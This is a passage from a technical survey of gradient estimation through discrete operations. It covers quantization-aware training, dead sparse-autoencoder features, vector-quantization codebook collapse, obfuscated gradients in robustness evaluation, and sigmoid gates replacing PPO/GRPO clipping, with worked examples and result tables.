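The bias can also be useful. Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, ask why QAT often rescues a network that fails when its weights are rounded after ordinary training. They argue that where QAT measures the gradient matters more than the extra training.

In one picture, the loss is a landscape with a river running through it. Ordinary training moves along the river, where the loss is low. A nearly flat strip, called the basin, lies on both sides of the river, and the ground rises steeply beyond it. A trained network sits in the basin, but rounding its weights can move it onto the slope.

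Suppose the loss across the river is zero for |y| ≤ 0.7 and 5(|y| − 0.7)² outside that range, and training has left the weight at y = 0.6. The gradient there is zero, so more full-precision training doesn't move the weight. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 1, where the loss is 0.45. QAT computes the gradient at 1, which is 10 · 0.3 = 3. With a learning rate of 0.01, the latent weight falls from 0.6 to 0.48 in four updates and then rounds to 0. This level is inside the basin, so the gradient is zero and the latent weight stops moving.

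Methods that round after training often use the curvature of the loss to choose between levels. In the flat basin the curvature is zero, so it does not reveal the slope. Li and colleagues construct a two-dimensional case in which such a method picks a point on the slope even though a good point is nearby. The excess loss is proportional to the steepness of the slope.

The recovery theorem covers a latent network that starts inside the basin while its rounded version lies outside. It assumes that the gradient outside the basin always has a component pointing back toward it of at least some minimum size, that rounding moves the weights by a bounded distance, that the basin is wide enough relative to that distance, and that the learning rate is small. Under these assumptions, the rounded network enters the basin within a bounded number of updates, and the bound is roughly inversely proportional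 to the learning rate. A coarser grid increases the bound and can remove the guarantee.

The width condition is strict. Even with a straight river and equal scaling in all directions, the basin must extend on each side by more than twice the largest rounding error. The basin in the two-dimensional case above is narrower than that, so the theorem doesn't apply to the failure that motivates it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the weight that started at 0.6 recovered without meeting it. The theorem also bounds only the time until the rounded network first enters the basin. It doesn't guarantee that the network stays there, so the network could still oscillate afterwards.

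### QAT against more ordinary training

To separate the effect of QAT from that of extra training, Li and colleagues gave both the same number of training epochs. On CIFAR-10, they took ResNets after 180 epochs. One copy got 20 epochs of QAT, and another got 20 more epochs of full-precision training followed by AdaRound. The ResNet figures are average accuracies over five seeds:

| Network and weight precision | QAT | More full-precision training, then rounding |
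|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 2 bits | 87.92% | 84.51% |
| ResNet-20, 3 bits | 91.19% | 91.08% |
| ResNet-20, 4 bits | 91.75% | 91.87% |
| ResNet-56, 2 bits | 90.50% | 89.07% |
| ResNet-56, 3 bits | 92.80% | 93.04% |
| ResNet-56, 4 bits | 93.42% | 93.46% |
| DeiT-Tiny, 3 bits | 66.60% | 56.73% |

DeiT-Tiny is a small vision transformer, tested here on ImageNet. Its weights were rounded with GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. The right-hand figure comes from one seed. At 2 bits, DeiT-Tiny reached 52.78% accuracy with QAT, compared with 72.14% at full precision.

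For the ResNets, QAT has a clear advantage only at 2 bits. This fits the basin model, in which a fine grid rarely puts a network on the slope. For DeiT-Tiny, the advantage extends to 3 bits. The accuracies don't prove that a basin is the reason, since any benefit of training with the rounded weights would give the same pattern. Plots of the loss along selected directions give more direct evidence. They show a flat region with steep sides, but they cover only a tiny part of a space with millions of dimensions.

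The language-model test used a Llama-style network with 213 million parameters and 4-bit floating-point (FP4) weights. After 60,000 steps of ordinary training, Li and colleagues applied either GPTQ or 3,000 steps of QAT on the same grid. The loss rose steadily along the straight line from the original weights to the GPTQ weights, but it first fell below its starting value along the line to the QAT weights. The two directions were almost at right angles, so the QAT change was not a smaller version of the GPTQ change.

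This test used a single seed, and Li and colleagues present it as a diagnostic, not a controlled comparison. They also report that QAT moved the weights a much shorter distance than GPTQ did. On a shared grid, no rounded network can be closer to the original weights than the one produced by rounding each weight to its nearest grid point. The QAT line may therefore end at the latent weights, in which case the two curves don't compare the networks that would be deployed.

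### Checking the gradient against the loss

One way to correct the bias is to measure whether a proposed change actually lowers the loss. Yang and Aamodt do this in their 2025 paper, *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, with a method called FOGZO. At each step it does the following:

1. Compute the STE gradient and scale it to length 1, giving a direction ĝ.
2. Mix it with a random direction u: v = √β · sĝ + √(1 − β) · u, where s is +1 or −1 at random.
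3. Measure the loss at two points, w + εv and w − εv, and use (L(w + εv) − L(w − εv))/(2ε) · v as the gradient.

The STE thus supplies only a direction, while the measured losses determine the sign and size of the step. If ε = 0.1, β = 1 and w = 0.47 in the one-weight example with a target of 0.4, the two test points are 0.57 and 0.37, which round to 1 and 0 and have losses of 0.18 and 0.08. The estimated gradient is +0.5, so w falls to 0.42 and then, by the same calculation, to 0.37. Both test points now round to 0, so the estimate is zero and the quantized weight stays at 0, the level with the lower loss.

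The share β starts at 1 and falls during training, so random directions contribute more towards the end. Yang and Aamodt chose this schedule because the STE tends to go wrong late in training, when a low learning rate also makes noisy gradients less harmful.

With the same number of updates, FOGZO improved accuracy over the STE by 1–8% on small vision transformers and 1–2% on ResNets. For language models of up to 0.3 billion parameters, it lowered perplexity by 1 to 22 points. Each update needs two extra forward passes, which can increase computation by more than half. FOGZO still needs far less computation than a purely random search for the gradient, with 796 times less to reach the same loss on a small MNIST network.

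### A late pull towards the grid

Tabesh, Safaryan and colleagues (2025), in *CAGE*, use a much cheaper correction. (Their method shares only its name with Kim's temperature rule for logic gates.) They look for a compromise between low loss and small rounding error, a point where the gradient of the loss exactly balances a pull towards the rounded weights. Each update therefore adds a term proportional to the rounding error:

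w ← w − η · (optimizer step + λ(w − Q(w))).

This is the same pull as in damping. The name stands for "curvature-aware gradient estimation", and one version scales the pull by Adam's running average of squared gradients, a rough measure of curvature. Most of the experiments use a version without this scaling, and the two perform almost identically. Tabesh and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the direction of the correction. They also prove that the method converges, but only for gradients measured at the latent weights and a quantizer without jumps, while the experiments use rounded weights.

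The correction stays off for the first 80–95% of training and then grows steadily. Early in training, weights cross many bins and their rounding errors largely cancel, so the correction would mostly add noise. In a language model with 50 million parameters, the rounding error rose throughout ordinary quantization-aware training and dropped sharply once the correction began.

With 4-bit weights and activations, a model with 800 million parameters had a perplexity of 12.48 without the correction and 12.18 with it, compared with 11.70 in 16 bits. The correction closed 38% of that gap, but only 11% for a model with 30 million parameters. For the same memory, 3-bit models trained with the correction had a lower loss than 4-bit models trained without it. The correction barely changed the time per update, which was 283.1 milliseconds with it and 282.7 without it for a model with 430 million parameters.

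### When the bias helps and when it harms

The weight that recovered and the weight that oscillated followed the same update rule, but the recovering weight could reach a level where the gradient was zero. The oscillating weight had a gradient of −0.4 at one level and +0.6 at the other, so it kept moving between them. Measuring gradients at rounded weights is therefore useful while it moves weights to better levels, but becomes harmful once they alternate between two neighbouring levels that both miss the target.

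Removing the bias altogether made the rounded model worse in Yang and Aamodt's regression test. One method in the test replaced rounding with random noise of the same size, so training never computed a gradient at the rounded weights. Oscillation almost disappeared, and the error of the unrounded model fell from 0.067 to 0.004. But the error of the rounded model, the one that matters, rose from 0.081 to 0.087.

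Wenshøj and colleagues go further and argue that oscillation itself makes QAT work. They trained networks with full-precision weights and added a term that pushes each weight towards the nearest rounding boundary. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned this way on CIFAR-10 and rounded to 3 bits had 84.9% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for QAT and 10.3% without the term. When rounded to 4 bits instead, the same network had 87.6% accuracy, while the 3-bit QAT network dropped to 17.4%. With only three weight levels, however, their method reached 44.6%, compared with 77.0% for QAT.

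These networks never used rounded weights to compute their outputs during training, so the jumps can't have affected what they learned. The results support the narrower claim that pushing latent weights towards the boundaries can make a network tolerate rounding. The failure with three levels suggests that on the coarsest grids a network also needs gradients computed with the rounded weights. Li and colleagues found that QAT helped ResNets most on these grids.

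Most of the evidence on timing favours leaving the bias alone at first and suppressing oscillation late. Damping that grew during training did better than constant damping, and freezing too many weights early lowered accuracy. The best time to start is less certain. CAGE uses a long delay, but the resets in the 20-billion-parameter model began after only 2,000 of about 16,000 steps and still closed half the gap.

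## Dead units, unused codes and gradients that hide sensitivity

Parts of a network that get no gradient stop learning. This can happen to units far from their cut-offs and to entries of a learned codebook that the network never selects. A zero gradient can also mislead people who test a finished model, because a model with hard steps may look insensitive to small input changes when it isn't.

### How a gate dies

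A unit trained with a windowed surrogate derivative, such as the cut-off identity, dies (stops learning for good) only if its input falls outside the window on practically every example. Suppose a gate opens when its input z is above 0, and z is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 across the training examples. The table gives the share of examples that open the gate and the share that fall inside each of two windows centred on 0.

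| Average z | Gate open | Inside the window from −1 to 1 | Inside a window of width 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 2,500 |
| −3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 230,000 |
| −6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 160 billion |

At an average of −3, the gate is almost always shut, but with the wide window it still learns from one example in 44. With the narrow window, it learns from only about one example in every 55 batches of 4,096. At −6, it is dead with either window. One oversized update can push a gate to −6, and no later gradient will bring it back, even if it would be useful. The sigmoid derivative is still 0.0025 at −6, so a gate trained with it can recover, though slowly.

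### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

A JumpReLU feature is stuck if its pre-activations all lie well below its threshold, because none of its parameters gets a gradient. The threshold gets none because no example falls in the window around it. The encoder weights get none because the JumpReLU is flat below the threshold, and the decoder direction gets none because its gradient is scaled by the feature's value, which is 0.

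Even with a window of 0.001, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found consistently few dead features and did not need to reinitialize any during training. They counted a feature as dead if it was active on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. Few features died probably because the threshold rises only while examples fall in the window, so it stops near the highest pre-activations, where an occasional example can still lower it.

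The narrow window may instead slow training. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a practitioner reports that the original method needed about 2 billion tokens, and that for roughly the first billion, the number of active features hardly responded to the sparsity penalty. A variant from Anthropic, described by Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) in *Circuits Updates*, had neither problem. It uses a much wider window and passes the surrogate gradient to all parameters, not just the thresholds. It also adds a penalty with a weight of 0.000003 on every feature that is off, which gives these features a gradient at any distance from the threshold. The small weight matters little for a dead feature, because the feature receives no other gradient and the Adam optimizer rescales this one. Conerly and colleagues call the penalty extremely helpful against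 dead features, but they give no figures and did not test each change separately.

### Features that are dead before training starts

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical TopK autoencoders on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Each autoencoder applied a ReLU before selecting the k largest values. Almost no features died on the language model GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure.

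The cause is a constant offset in the activations. If w is a feature's encoder weights and μ is the average activation, the pre-activation at the start of training is

z = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

The first term is the same for every input. Suppose one entry of x is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. If a feature's weight on that entry is −0.01, the entry contributes about −10 and the feature is never above zero, while a weight of +0.01 contributes about +10 and makes the feature positive on every input.

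Simon and colleagues measure the offset by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random initial weights, the probability that a feature stays below zero on all of 100,000 examples is about Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This gives 0.001% at γ = 1, 30% at γ = 8 and 39% at γ = 15.

Many more features die because they never win one of the k places. If 64 of 8,192 features can be active at once, a similar formula predicts that 97% die in total for γ = 8 and 98% for γ = 15. The measured rates before training were 83% for the protein model ESM3, with γ of about 8, and 98% for AlphaFold3, with γ of about 15. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlations between γ and the death rates were 0.82 and 0.89 for the two kinds of death.

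Training revives features that lost the competition much faster than features stuck below zero. On artificial data with γ = 20, the first group came back within about 200,000 steps, as the winning features shrank. The second group can return only after the shared bias that the autoencoder subtracts from every input has been trained to match the offset. At γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

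A common remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to medical search, this loss cut the number of dead features from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. But it also passes through a ReLU, so it gives no gradient to a feature stuck below zero. In ESM3, it lowered the share of dead features from about 75% to 25%. Setting the bias to the centre of the activations before training kept that share near zero.

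Centring also made the features more useful. A centred ESM3 autoencoder with 2,048 features captured 100 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 features captured 73. Centring was not enough for the genome model Evo1, where four directions hold 99% of the variance and most features can't rank high enough to become active. Rescaling all directions to equal variance fixed this problem.

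Some features that count as dead are just rarely active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that more features appear dead when only about 15 may be active, even with the auxiliary loss, but that these features still fire occasionally.

### Noise moves a learned threshold off its target

In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) added random noise to the pre-activations of JumpReLU autoencoders, hoping to get more general features. Their loss penalized any departure from 256 active features.

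| Initial noise (standard deviation) | Active features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 269.5 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 270 | 78% |
| 0.14 | 268 | 71% |
| 0.17 | 319 | 68% |
| 0.22 | 331 | 63% |
| 0.37 | 203 | 47% |
| 0.61 | 122 | 34% |

Weak noise left the number of active features unchanged, moderate noise raised it, and strong noise cut it by more than half. The standard deviation across seeds was below 6 features, so chance doesn't explain these changes. Baker and Li suggest that strong noise pushes values below the threshold faster than the penalty can lower the threshold. This explanation fits the last two rows but not the overshoot at 0.17 and 0.22.

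Short training may have contributed. These models were trained on about 10 million tokens (10,000 steps of 1,024 tokens), while the LessWrong practitioner saw thresholds respond after a billion. All were also small and trained on a one-layer language model.

TopK keeps the number of active features fixed, but noise changes which ones it selects. At a noise level of 0.22, two passes over the same token shared 11% of the features active in either pass, little more than the 7% expected by chance. For JumpReLU, the overlap was 55%.

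### Codes that nothing selects

Vector quantization extends rounding from single numbers to vectors. An encoder turns a patch of an image or a slice of sound into a vector e. The quantizer replaces e with the nearest entry q in a learned list, the codebook, and a decoder reconstructs the input from q. The patch or slice can then be stored as q's index in the codebook, and other models can process these indices like words. The standard design is the vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE).

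Training uses the straight-through estimator (STE), which here copies the gradient at q to e. A commitment loss pulls e towards q, and each codebook entry moves towards the vectors that selected it. An entry that no vector selects stays where it is, while the encoder keeps changing and its outputs drift away from that entry. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) examined an image classifier in which more than 95% of the codes were soon unused, a problem researchers call codebook collapse.

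Huh and colleagues compared remedies on a ResNet-18 with 1,024 codes and 100 image classes. They initialised the codes either randomly or at the cluster centres of encoder outputs.

| Remedy | Codes in use, random start | Accuracy | Codes in use, clustered start | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 59.3% | 81.4% | 67.0% |
| Random choice that favours near codes | 16.3% | 60.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% |
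| New clustering every epoch | 99.0% | 62.7% | 99.2% | 63.7% |
| Replacing codes unused for 20 steps | 99.9% | 68.6% | 99.8% | 69.3% |

Replacing unused codes worked best. Re-clustering the codes every epoch also brought nearly all of them into use. But when the codes had also been initialized by clustering, re-clustering gave lower accuracy than no remedy, because the rest of the network had to readjust to new codes each time and could no longer do so once the learning rate was low.

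One way to update unused codes is to write every code as a shared mean plus a shared scale times the code's own vector. The shared mean and scale get a gradient from every selected code, so the unselected codes move too. On ResNet-18, this raised accuracy from 64.1% to 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for replacing unused codes. On a small vision transformer, replacement did better.

Huh and colleagues also warn against judging the STE by how close the copied gradient is to the gradient without quantization. In a collapsed codebook, the two gradients become almost equal because the encoder learns to match the few remaining codes exactly.

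### Copying ignores where the vector lay in its cell

The cell of a code q is the set of vectors that are closer to q than to any other code. The STE gives every vector in the cell the decoder's gradient at q, however far the vector is from q. If that gradient is the same for all of them, they move by the same amount and stay the same distance apart.

Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, make the gradient depend on position. They write q as a rotated and rescaled copy of e:

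q = (‖q‖/‖e‖) · R · e,

where R is the rotation that turns e to point along q. The forward pass still gives q. The backward pass treats the rotation and the scale as constants, so the gradient turns back through the same angle on its way to e.

Suppose q = (1, 0) and its cell contains two vectors, one at q and one of length 1 at an angle of 30 degrees to it. They are 0.52 apart. If the update at q is a step of 0.1 directly away from the origin, the STE moves both vectors 0.1 to the right, so they stay 0.52 apart. The rotation trick moves each vector 0.1 outwards along its own direction, so the distance grows to 0.57. If the update points towards the origin instead, the rotation trick reduces the distance to 0.47. Outward updates can therefore push vectors at the edge of the cell into a neighbouring cell with an unused code, while inward updates gather vectors around q.

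The effect depends on where the origin lies relative to the vectors. If all the vectors are far from it, the angles between them are small and the method behaves almost like the STE. If codes lie very close to the origin, the angles can exceed 90 degrees, and Fifty and colleagues expect the method to do worse than the STE.

The comparison used otherwise identical settings. Reconstruction FID measures how much the reconstructed images differ statistically from the originals, so lower is better. VQGAN is a VQ-VAE trained to produce realistic images, and ViT-VQGAN is a transformer version.

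| Model | Codes | Codes in use, STE | Codes in use, rotation | FID, STE | FID, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE | 1,024 | 100% | 97% | 106.1 | 85.7 |
| VQ-VAE | 8,192 | 100% | 99% | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| VQGAN, faces | 1,024 | 27% | 99% | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| VQGAN, ImageNet | 8,192 | 15% | 86% | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| VQGAN, ImageNet | 16,384 | 2% | 27% | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| ViT-VQGAN | 8,192 | 0.3% | 2.2% | 29.2 | 11.2 |

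The largest gains came where the STE had left most codes unused. In the first two rows it already used every code and the FID still improved, so better codebook use can't fully explain the gains. In the first row, the plain reconstruction error rose slightly, from 0.115 to 0.122. The drop from 5.0 to 1.1 is also partly due to a weak baseline, since the Gumbel-softmax reached 1.7 on the same model.

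Fifty and colleagues also computed the exact gradient at e with a second pass that skipped the quantizer. In the second row's setting, this gave an FID of 25.4, worse than the STE. They suggest this is because the exact gradient trains the encoder for a network without quantization, while the decoder receives quantized vectors.

### A fully used codebook can still be poor

Collapse is still common in plain vector quantization. In *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026), a study of vehicles that share sensor data, only four of 1,024 codes were still getting significant updates by epoch 11. SimVQ, which learns a transformation of the code space, kept codebook use high. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) attribute collapse to the changing encoder, as Huh and colleagues did. They reach nearly full use by passing the encoder's drift on to unselected codes or by transforming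 the whole codebook at once. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) finds that periodically resetting unused codes improves reconstruction.

These results suggest that unused codes are caused mainly by the moving encoder rather than the copied gradient. When Huh and colleagues gave the codes a shared mean and scale, the effective number of codes in use rose from 11 to 648 in one network, even though the copied gradient was still in place.

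Full use does not guarantee a good code, however. Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, found that an audio model with 512-dimensional vectors used all of its 4,096 codes, but that the vectors varied almost entirely along four directions. They trace this to the moment when quantization begins:

1. An autoencoder learns the directions in its data one after another, starting with those that vary most.
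2. A codebook of 16,384 entries can transmit at most 14 bits per vector. The best use of those bits is on the directions with the most variance, so the codes ignore the weaker ones.
3. In an ignored direction, the decoder receives nothing and does not learn. The copied gradient pushes the encoder to strengthen the direction, while the commitment loss pulls it back towards zero. In their simplified linear model the two cancel exactly, and the direction never develops.

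Their remedy is to train without the quantizer first and add it later. All the VQGAN runs below had 100,000 training steps in total. Dimension here means the number of directions that hold 99% of the codebook's variance.

| Method | Codes | In use | Dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16,384 | 8.0% | 2 | 81.0 |
| Replacing unused codes | 16,384 | 99.9% | 3 | 69.7 |
| Replacement after 40,000 steps without quantizer | 16,384 | 99.8% | 17 | 50.6 |
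| Plain | 65,536 | 2.2% | 2 | 83.6 |
| Replacing unused codes | 65,536 | 47.0% | 5 | 67.9 |
| Replacement after 40,000 steps without quantizer | 65,536 | 97.0% | 18 | 43.9 |

At 16,384 codes, replacement alone brought code use to 99.9%, so the further drop in FID must come from something else, and the obvious candidate is the extra dimensions. More dimensions don't always help. In the audio model with 4,096 codes, the late start raised the dimension from 4 to 11 but slightly lowered a measure of speech intelligibility. In theory, removing the commitment loss should also free the ignored directions, but in VQGAN it made the final loss worse.

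### A zero gradient is not evidence of robustness

Evaluators test a classifier's robustness by searching for a small change to the input that alters its answer. The search usually follows the gradient of the output with respect to the input. If the classifier contains a hard step, this gradient can be zero even though such a change exists.

Suppose a model rounds the brightness of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before it classifies an image. The gradient is then zero for every pixel. If every pixel's brightness increases by 0.002 and the values are evenly spread, about 2% of the pixels cross a rounding boundary, and each of those jumps by 0.1. The average change after rounding is 0.02 · 0.1 = 0.002, the same as before rounding, even though the gradient is zero.

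A zero gradient can also be accurate. If an input lies well outside a clip's limits, a small change to it has no effect on the output. A step's output stays the same until the input crosses the cut-off, but the gradient doesn't show how far away the cut-off is.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences against deliberately altered inputs, all presented at one 2018 conference. Seven of them relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Under tests adapted to each defence, six of the seven failed completely and one failed in part. The original evaluations had overestimated robustness because the searches used in them missed harmful changes that existed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention work on such defences as one application of straight-through estimators.

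*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out what evaluators now expect. Tests should target the specific defence, with full knowledge of how it works, and at least one should not use gradients. Evaluators should also check that accuracy falls as they allow larger changes to the input, and that it drops to the level of guessing when the changes are very large. If it stays high, the search for harmful changes is failing and the robustness figure means little. Passing all these checks doesn't rule out a harmful change that the tests missed. Only a mathematical proof can rule one out, by showing that no change below a given size alters the answer.

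## Soft gates in place of clipping in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. For example, a language model writes several responses to a maths problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in correct responses more likely and those in wrong responses less likely. The most common algorithms use a clip that sets the gradient to zero for some of these tokens. Several research groups have replaced this clip with a sigmoid gate, a penalty or random sampling.

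Unlike a rounded weight or a thresholded feature, this clip is part of the training objective, not the model, so the finished model has no hard step and no discretization gap. The zero gradient is deliberate, because it keeps training from pushing a token's probability too far based on old samples. A replacement that only restores the gradient may therefore make training worse.

### The importance ratio and the clipped objective

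A reward has no derivative with respect to the model's weights, so these algorithms build on REINFORCE, which needs only the value of the outcome. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives every token in a response the advantage

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0, tokens in the correct responses get A = 1.73 and tokens in the other responses get A = −0.58. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the 2017 algorithm from which GRPO takes its clip, estimates the advantage with a second network instead.

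Generating responses takes a lot of computation, so training often makes several updates with each batch. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote the responses. The importance ratio measures the change for each token:

r = π / π_old,

where π is the token's probability under the current model and π_old its probability under the model that wrote the response. Without a clip, training maximizes the average of r · A. The gradient for one token is then A · r · ∇log π, where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the weights. The clipped objective is

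min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), typically with ε = 0.2.

Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, so r = 1.3. If A = 1, the objective is the smaller of 1.3 and 1.2. It stays at 1.2 when r changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. If A = −1, the objective is the smaller of −1.3 and −1.2, which is −1.3, and the full gradient pushes the probability back down. The table shows the gradient weight, which is the slope of the objective in r divided by A:

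| Advantage | r below 0.8 | r from 0.8 to 1.2 | r above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The clip blocks a token's gradient only if the token's probability has left the band in the direction the advantage favours. A token whose probability has moved the wrong way keeps its full gradient. *KLip-PPO* (2026) and *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) both point out that the objective has no lower limit when the advantage is negative and the ratio is high.

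According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further out but sets no hard bound on the update itself. Because all tokens share the model's weights, the gradients of other tokens can still push a clipped token's ratio further out. On the first update with a batch, every ratio is 1 if the software computes both probabilities identically, so the clip has no effect.

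*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) treats this clip much as a straight-through estimator would, so the blocked tokens still get a gradient. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From log π to π* how this can destabilize training when the advantage is negative and the ratio is low. In that case, Klear-Reasoner's method gives ∇log π a constant weight of 0.8, and since ∇log π = ∇π/π, the weight on ∇π is 0.8/π. For a token whose probability has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, this weight is 800, compared with 10 without the clip.

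Fu and colleagues instead shrink the gradient gradually outside the band. Where clipping would remove the gradient because the ratio r is below 0.8, they multiply the unclipped gradient by (r/0.8)ⁿ. Where clipping would remove it because r is above 1.2, they multiply by (1.2/r)^(1/m). The settings n and m are whole numbers. Both factors equal 1 at the edge of the band, and tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way keep their full gradient.

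### A sigmoid gate in place of the clip

Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, replace the clipped ratio with a sigmoid. Their method, SAPO, maximizes the average of f(r) · A, where

f(r) = (4/β) · σ(β(r − 1)).

They call β a temperature, but it multiplies the input, so it is a sharpness. The slope of σ(β(r − 1)) is βσ(1 − σ), and the factor 4/β turns this into 4σ(1 − σ). Since σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = 1/(e^(x/2) + e^(−x/2))², the gradient weight is

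f′(r) = sech²(β(r − 1)/2), with sech x = 2/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

This is a bell-shaped curve with a peak of 1 at r = 1 for every β, so the first update with a batch is the same as without a gate. For a positive advantage, the weights compare as follows:

| Ratio r | Clip, ε = 0.2 | Gate, β = 1 | Gate, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.0002 |

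At β = 1 the gate barely reduces the gradient. A ratio cannot fall below 0, and between 0 and 1 the weight never drops below 0.79. So when the probability of a token in a wrong response has fallen almost to zero, the token keeps nearly four fifths of its unclipped gradient, whereas the clip would block it.

At β = 10 the gate does weaken updates that push the policy further from the old one, but it also weakens those that bring it back. If a token from a wrong response has become 1.5 times as likely, the clip keeps the full gradient that would make it less likely again, while the gate keeps only 3% of it.

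Gao and colleagues use a slightly higher sharpness for negative advantages than for positive ones because they expect updates with negative advantages to be less stable. Such an update lowers the probability of one token and raises the scores of all the others, few of which are suitable in a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of tokens. However, each score rises in proportion to the token's current probability, so most of the increase goes to tokens that the model already considered likely.

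### The Qwen team's comparison

The main experiment trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, on maths problems, with four updates per batch. The sharpness was 1.0 for positive advantages and 1.05 for negative ones. One baseline was GRPO with routing replay, which makes the model reuse its earlier choice of experts when it recomputes probabilities. The other was GSPO, which takes the geometric mean of a response's token ratios and clips the whole response if that mean is outside the band.

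Both baselines collapsed early in training, while SAPO remained stable for longer and reached higher accuracy on three sets of competition problems. Gao and colleagues also report that SAPO outperformed both baselines on a version of the model that handles images, and they used SAPO to train their Qwen3-VL models.

They then varied the sharpness for negative advantages. Training was most stable at 1.05, less so at 1.0 and least stable at 0.95. These settings give very similar gates, with the weights at 1.05 and 0.95 never differing by more than 0.04 for ratios between 0 and 1. Either training is extremely sensitive to these tokens or chance played a part, and the paper reports no repeated runs that could show which.

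The ratios measured on more than a billion tokens were sharply concentrated around 1. With β near 1, almost every token therefore gets almost its full gradient, so the experiment is close to a comparison of clipped and unclipped training.

They also argue that the gate combines the advantages of clipping tokens and clipping responses. If the ratios are close to 1, the average token gate in a response differs from a single gate on the whole response by at most β²/4 times the variance of the log ratios. The measured variance was typically below 0.02, which gives a difference of at most 0.005 at β = 1. At β = 10 the limit is 0.5, which is too loose to support the argument for sharper gates.

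### A smaller model needed a sharper gate

In *A Systematic Study of Gate Functions in Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Denisov, Glazyrina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems with two updates per batch. With a gate based on the error function, whose weight follows a bell curve, training collapsed at a sharpness of about 1. Rewards were highest with a sharpness of 10 for positive advantages and 12 for negative ones, while 13 and 15 restricted the updates too much. They report similar behaviour for their other gates, including the sigmoid.

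The table shows accuracy in percent for the best settings. It also gives the ratio, calculated from the formulas, at which each gate's weight falls to one half when β = 10.

| Method | Weight is ½ at | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 80.3 | 56.6 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, ε = 0.2 | (0 above 1.2) | 80.6 | 58.6 | 8.3 |
| Sigmoid gate | 1.18 | 82.2 | 57.8 | 8.3 |
| Error-function gate | 1.12 | 82.7 | 56.2 | 10.0 |
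| Arctangent gate | 1.10 | 82.3 | 55.8 | 5.0 |
| Softsign gate | 1.08 | 82.8 | 57.2 | 5.0 |

All four gates scored higher than GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and lower on the harder MATH500. The differences are small. The sigmoid gate solved about 21 more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems than GRPO did, and four fewer MATH500 problems. The AIME scores are consistent with a set of 60 problems, in which case the difference between 8.3 and 10.0 would be one correct answer.

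The same β also gives gates of different widths, so the table does not isolate the effect of shape.

With soft gates, the models learned the required answer format about four times faster than with GRPO, and their choice of tokens stayed more varied. Denisov and colleagues tuned the gates' sharpness but tried GRPO with only one clipping range, ε = 0.2.

The best sharpness thus differs by a factor of ten between the two studies. They use different models, data and numbers of updates per batch, and any of these can change how far the ratios spread and therefore which sharpness works best.

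### Penalties that pull tokens back

A clip stops pushing a token at the edge of the band but does not bring it back. Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty:

r · A − |A| · (r − 1)²/(2ε).

For a positive advantage, the gradient weight is 1 − (r − 1)/ε. At ε = 0.2 it is 0.5 at r = 1.1, zero at r = 1.2 and −1.5 at r = 1.5. The objective is therefore highest at r = 1 + ε, the edge of PPO's band, and beyond that edge the gradient pushes the ratio back towards it.

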